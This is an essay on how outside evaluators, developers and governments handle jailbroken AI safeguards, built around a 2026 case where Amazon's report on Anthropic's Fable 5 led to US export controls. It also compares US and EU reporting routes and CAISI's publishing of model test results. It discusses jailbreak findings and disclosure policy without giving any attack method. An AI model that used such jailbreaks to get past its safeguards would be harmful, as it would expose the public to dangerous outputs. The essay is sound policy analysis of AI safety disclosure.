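Amazon had reasons to keep quiet, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. But it also develops competing models and, as a large cloud provider, has an interest in preventing cyberattacks. Its investment makes sabotage an unlikely motive. The motives of the other five companies are impossible to judge while nobody knows who they are.

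Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in a low severity rating. It also chose Moussouris, the outside expert who supported one. She may still be right, and Anthropic's tests on other models support her assessment. But a reviewer whom both Anthropic and Amazon had accepted would have been harder to dismiss.

The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. Amazon's report may have given the administration an opportunity to make a decision that some officials already wanted.

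Politics may have affected how officials treated the expert evidence. Kahn relays an Axios report that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's decision to consult her might have helped bring on the controls. If consulting her did contribute, Anthropic must have had Amazon's report before the order arrived, and asking for an outside opinion on severity made its position worse.

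### Telling an authority before severity is agreed

No neutral expert is known to have graded the finding before the Commerce Department sent its letter. Developers had no shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and Anthropic and its partners drafted one only afterwards. But the department has its own testers at CAISI. Anthropic says they later thought highly even of the original safeguards, whose failure had prompted the ban. A few days of testing before the order might have led to a narrower response.

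The H5N1 board, which could only advise, deliberated for more than five weeks before making its first recommendation. The Commerce Department acted about a day after Jassy's call, and it had the power to compel a company. Five weeks may be too long to wait when a finding is dangerous, but one day doesn't leave enough time to check much.

Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, but the government acted only against Anthropic. An evaluator who contacts an authority should put such caveats in writing, beside the results for comparable models. It should also say what it wants the authority to do, such as test the model within a week or take it offline, so that officials don't have to guess.

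Suspending a leading model over every narrow jailbreak would make it nearly impossible to keep the model available. If the 11 jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue that worked on Fable 5 had each led to an 18-day suspension, with no overlap, the model would have been offline for 198 days. A government therefore needs a threshold for acting and a way to grade findings against it.

Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, as saying that the order "even bans Canadians and Brits employed at Anthropic" from working on the models. But in principle the order still let Americans use them, although a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told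 Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress hadn't written the underlying laws with publicly available AI systems in mind.

### Official routes for a report

President Trump signed the executive order that officials wanted to test, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before the ban. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, working with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that volunteer (section 2(d)). He also asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to their most capable models (section 3). He added that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

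The ban rested on export law, so it didn't formally contradict this, but in practice the difference was small. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". An official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in reports and deciding which flaws to handle first. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* adds that its administrators were still building a system for passing reports on without leaks. The officials in the H5N1 case also started without such a system, though Gold Eagle at least has an established platform for receiving reports.

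Outsiders can use that platform. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* describes an earlier version, where people could report software flaws anonymously but couldn't join the discussion of their case if they did. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* warns that after 17 November 2026, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must use the new version, although the old portal still reaches CERT/CC.

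But the clearinghouse doesn't handle weak safeguards. Its job is to confirm flaws in software and distribute patches, and nobody can distribute a patch for a chatbot that answers questions about pathogens. If a jailbroken model finds a new security flaw in a web browser, the evaluator can report that flaw to the clearinghouse but can't report the jailbreak there.

Companies also have legal reasons for caution. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that a 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Anyone planning to rely on this protection should first check that Congress has renewed it.

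Anthropic's promise comes closer to covering safeguards. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic said it would quickly notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards so that officials could test them. It also agreed to take part in the clearinghouse. An outsider can start this process by reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic, but Anthropic decides whether the jailbreak is significant. It has set no deadline for telling the government, and the promise doesn't bind any other developer.

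The European Union has a more formal procedure. Under Article 90 of its AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons in writing. The Commission can then demand information from the developer and evaluate the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

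An outside evaluator can't issue an alert, but it can send its evidence to a panel that can. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. That duty applies to actual harm, such as a death or a disrupted power supply, so a developer that learns of a jailbreak nobody has used may not have to report it.

| Route | Open to an outside evaluator? | What it covers | Who has to act |
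| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US clearinghouse | Yes, through CISA's platform | Software flaws | Nobody, because taking part is voluntary |
| Anthropic's promise | Indirectly, by reporting to Anthropic | Jailbreaks and misuse that Anthropic considers significant | Anthropic, by its own commitment |
| EU qualified alert | Indirectly, by persuading the panel | Models that pose a concrete risk at EU level | The Commission may act, and the developer must then cooperate |
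| EU incident reports | No | Serious harm | Developers of the most capable models |

None of these routes lets an outside evaluator send proof of a named model's weak biological safeguards directly to a government. If Amazon's report had gone through a procedure like the EU's, officials would have had to write down their reasons before acting. Anthropic says that in the American case the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had shared only verbal evidence by that evening.

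### What CAISI publishes about Chinese and American models

Governments also test models themselves and choose which results to publish. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of several named models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

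In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which tested its cyber capability, not its safeguards. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for leading American models, which the agencies left unnamed. The average doesn't show how much the American models' scores differ. Four models would average about 76% if all of them scored close to it, or if one scored 95% and the others 70%. A company trying to defend itself would want to know whether one model scored much higher than the rest, and which one.

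CAISI's record on American models only partly supports the charge of bias. In November 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published a test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards they tested in most cases. The result was about as unflattering as DeepSeek's, and the institute named the model when it published it.

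More recently, the public has often heard about CAISI's work from the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and said it had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 in its own words, without giving a score or describing the tests.

Some of this difference is reasonable. American developers give CAISI early access under confidentiality agreements, and might stop if it published every bad result immediately. CAISI can test downloadable Chinese models without anyone's permission, so it has made no such agreements about them. An embargo is also more useful for a closed model.

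These reasons justify delaying publication about American models, but not publishing less about them. Suppose Model A comes from an American company and Model B from a Chinese one. CAISI asks both the same 200 questions, each model answers 60, and CAISI publishes only the result for Model B. A hospital that read the report would reasonably but wrongly conclude that Model A was safer.

CAISI could avoid this by announcing which models it will test and which figures it will publish for each. It could give a developer a fixed period to fix a closed model, then release the same figures for every model in the comparison. If a developer still refused to take part, CAISI could say so and test the public version of the model as an ordinary customer.

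### When early notice is worth the risk

The best reason to tell a government early is that the government can protect people who don't use the model. It may have intelligence that a criminal group is already trying a technique. It can also reach developers that don't answer outsiders, as when xAI didn't answer Barton-Cooper. Early notice worked fairly well for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, because the NSA could urge sensitive networks to change their encryption before any details were public.

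Secrecy is a bigger problem when the government has its own uses for a weakness. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it might prefer that some flaws stay unrepaired. An evaluator should report to the developer as well, and keep to its own publication date. It should also avoid confidentiality terms that would let an agency postpone publication indefinitely.

A government's copy of a finding can also leak. Moussouris told Geller that a central store of unpatched software flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries". She also thought CERT/CC had too few analysts for the clearinghouse's workload, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. A leak of working biological jailbreaks would be even more dangerous. At first, officials need only the model's name and version, the hazard area, the failure rate and the general class of method. Their testers can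 see the exact prompts later, on the evaluator's equipment.

The threat of an abrupt ban can discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant ones, but after June every developer knows that doing so could get its main product banned. That gives developers a reason to rate jailbreaks as insignificant, or to avoid looking for them. An outside researcher who doesn't want to cause a ban might also keep quiet, or post the finding anonymously. Officials could reduce these incentives by promising to have the finding tested and hear the developer's response before restricting a model, unless attackers are already causing serious harm.

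The order in which an evaluator should tell people about a weakness depends on how dangerous it is. If a jailbreak is narrow and other models can match its results, the evaluator has little reason to involve a government before the developer has had time to respond. For a universal biological jailbreak of a leading model, it makes sense to tell the developer and the government's technical testers on the same day, with a written request for an urgent test. If another model has the same weakness, the government can also ask the companies that host it to add filters, which may be faster than having the evaluator contact each company.
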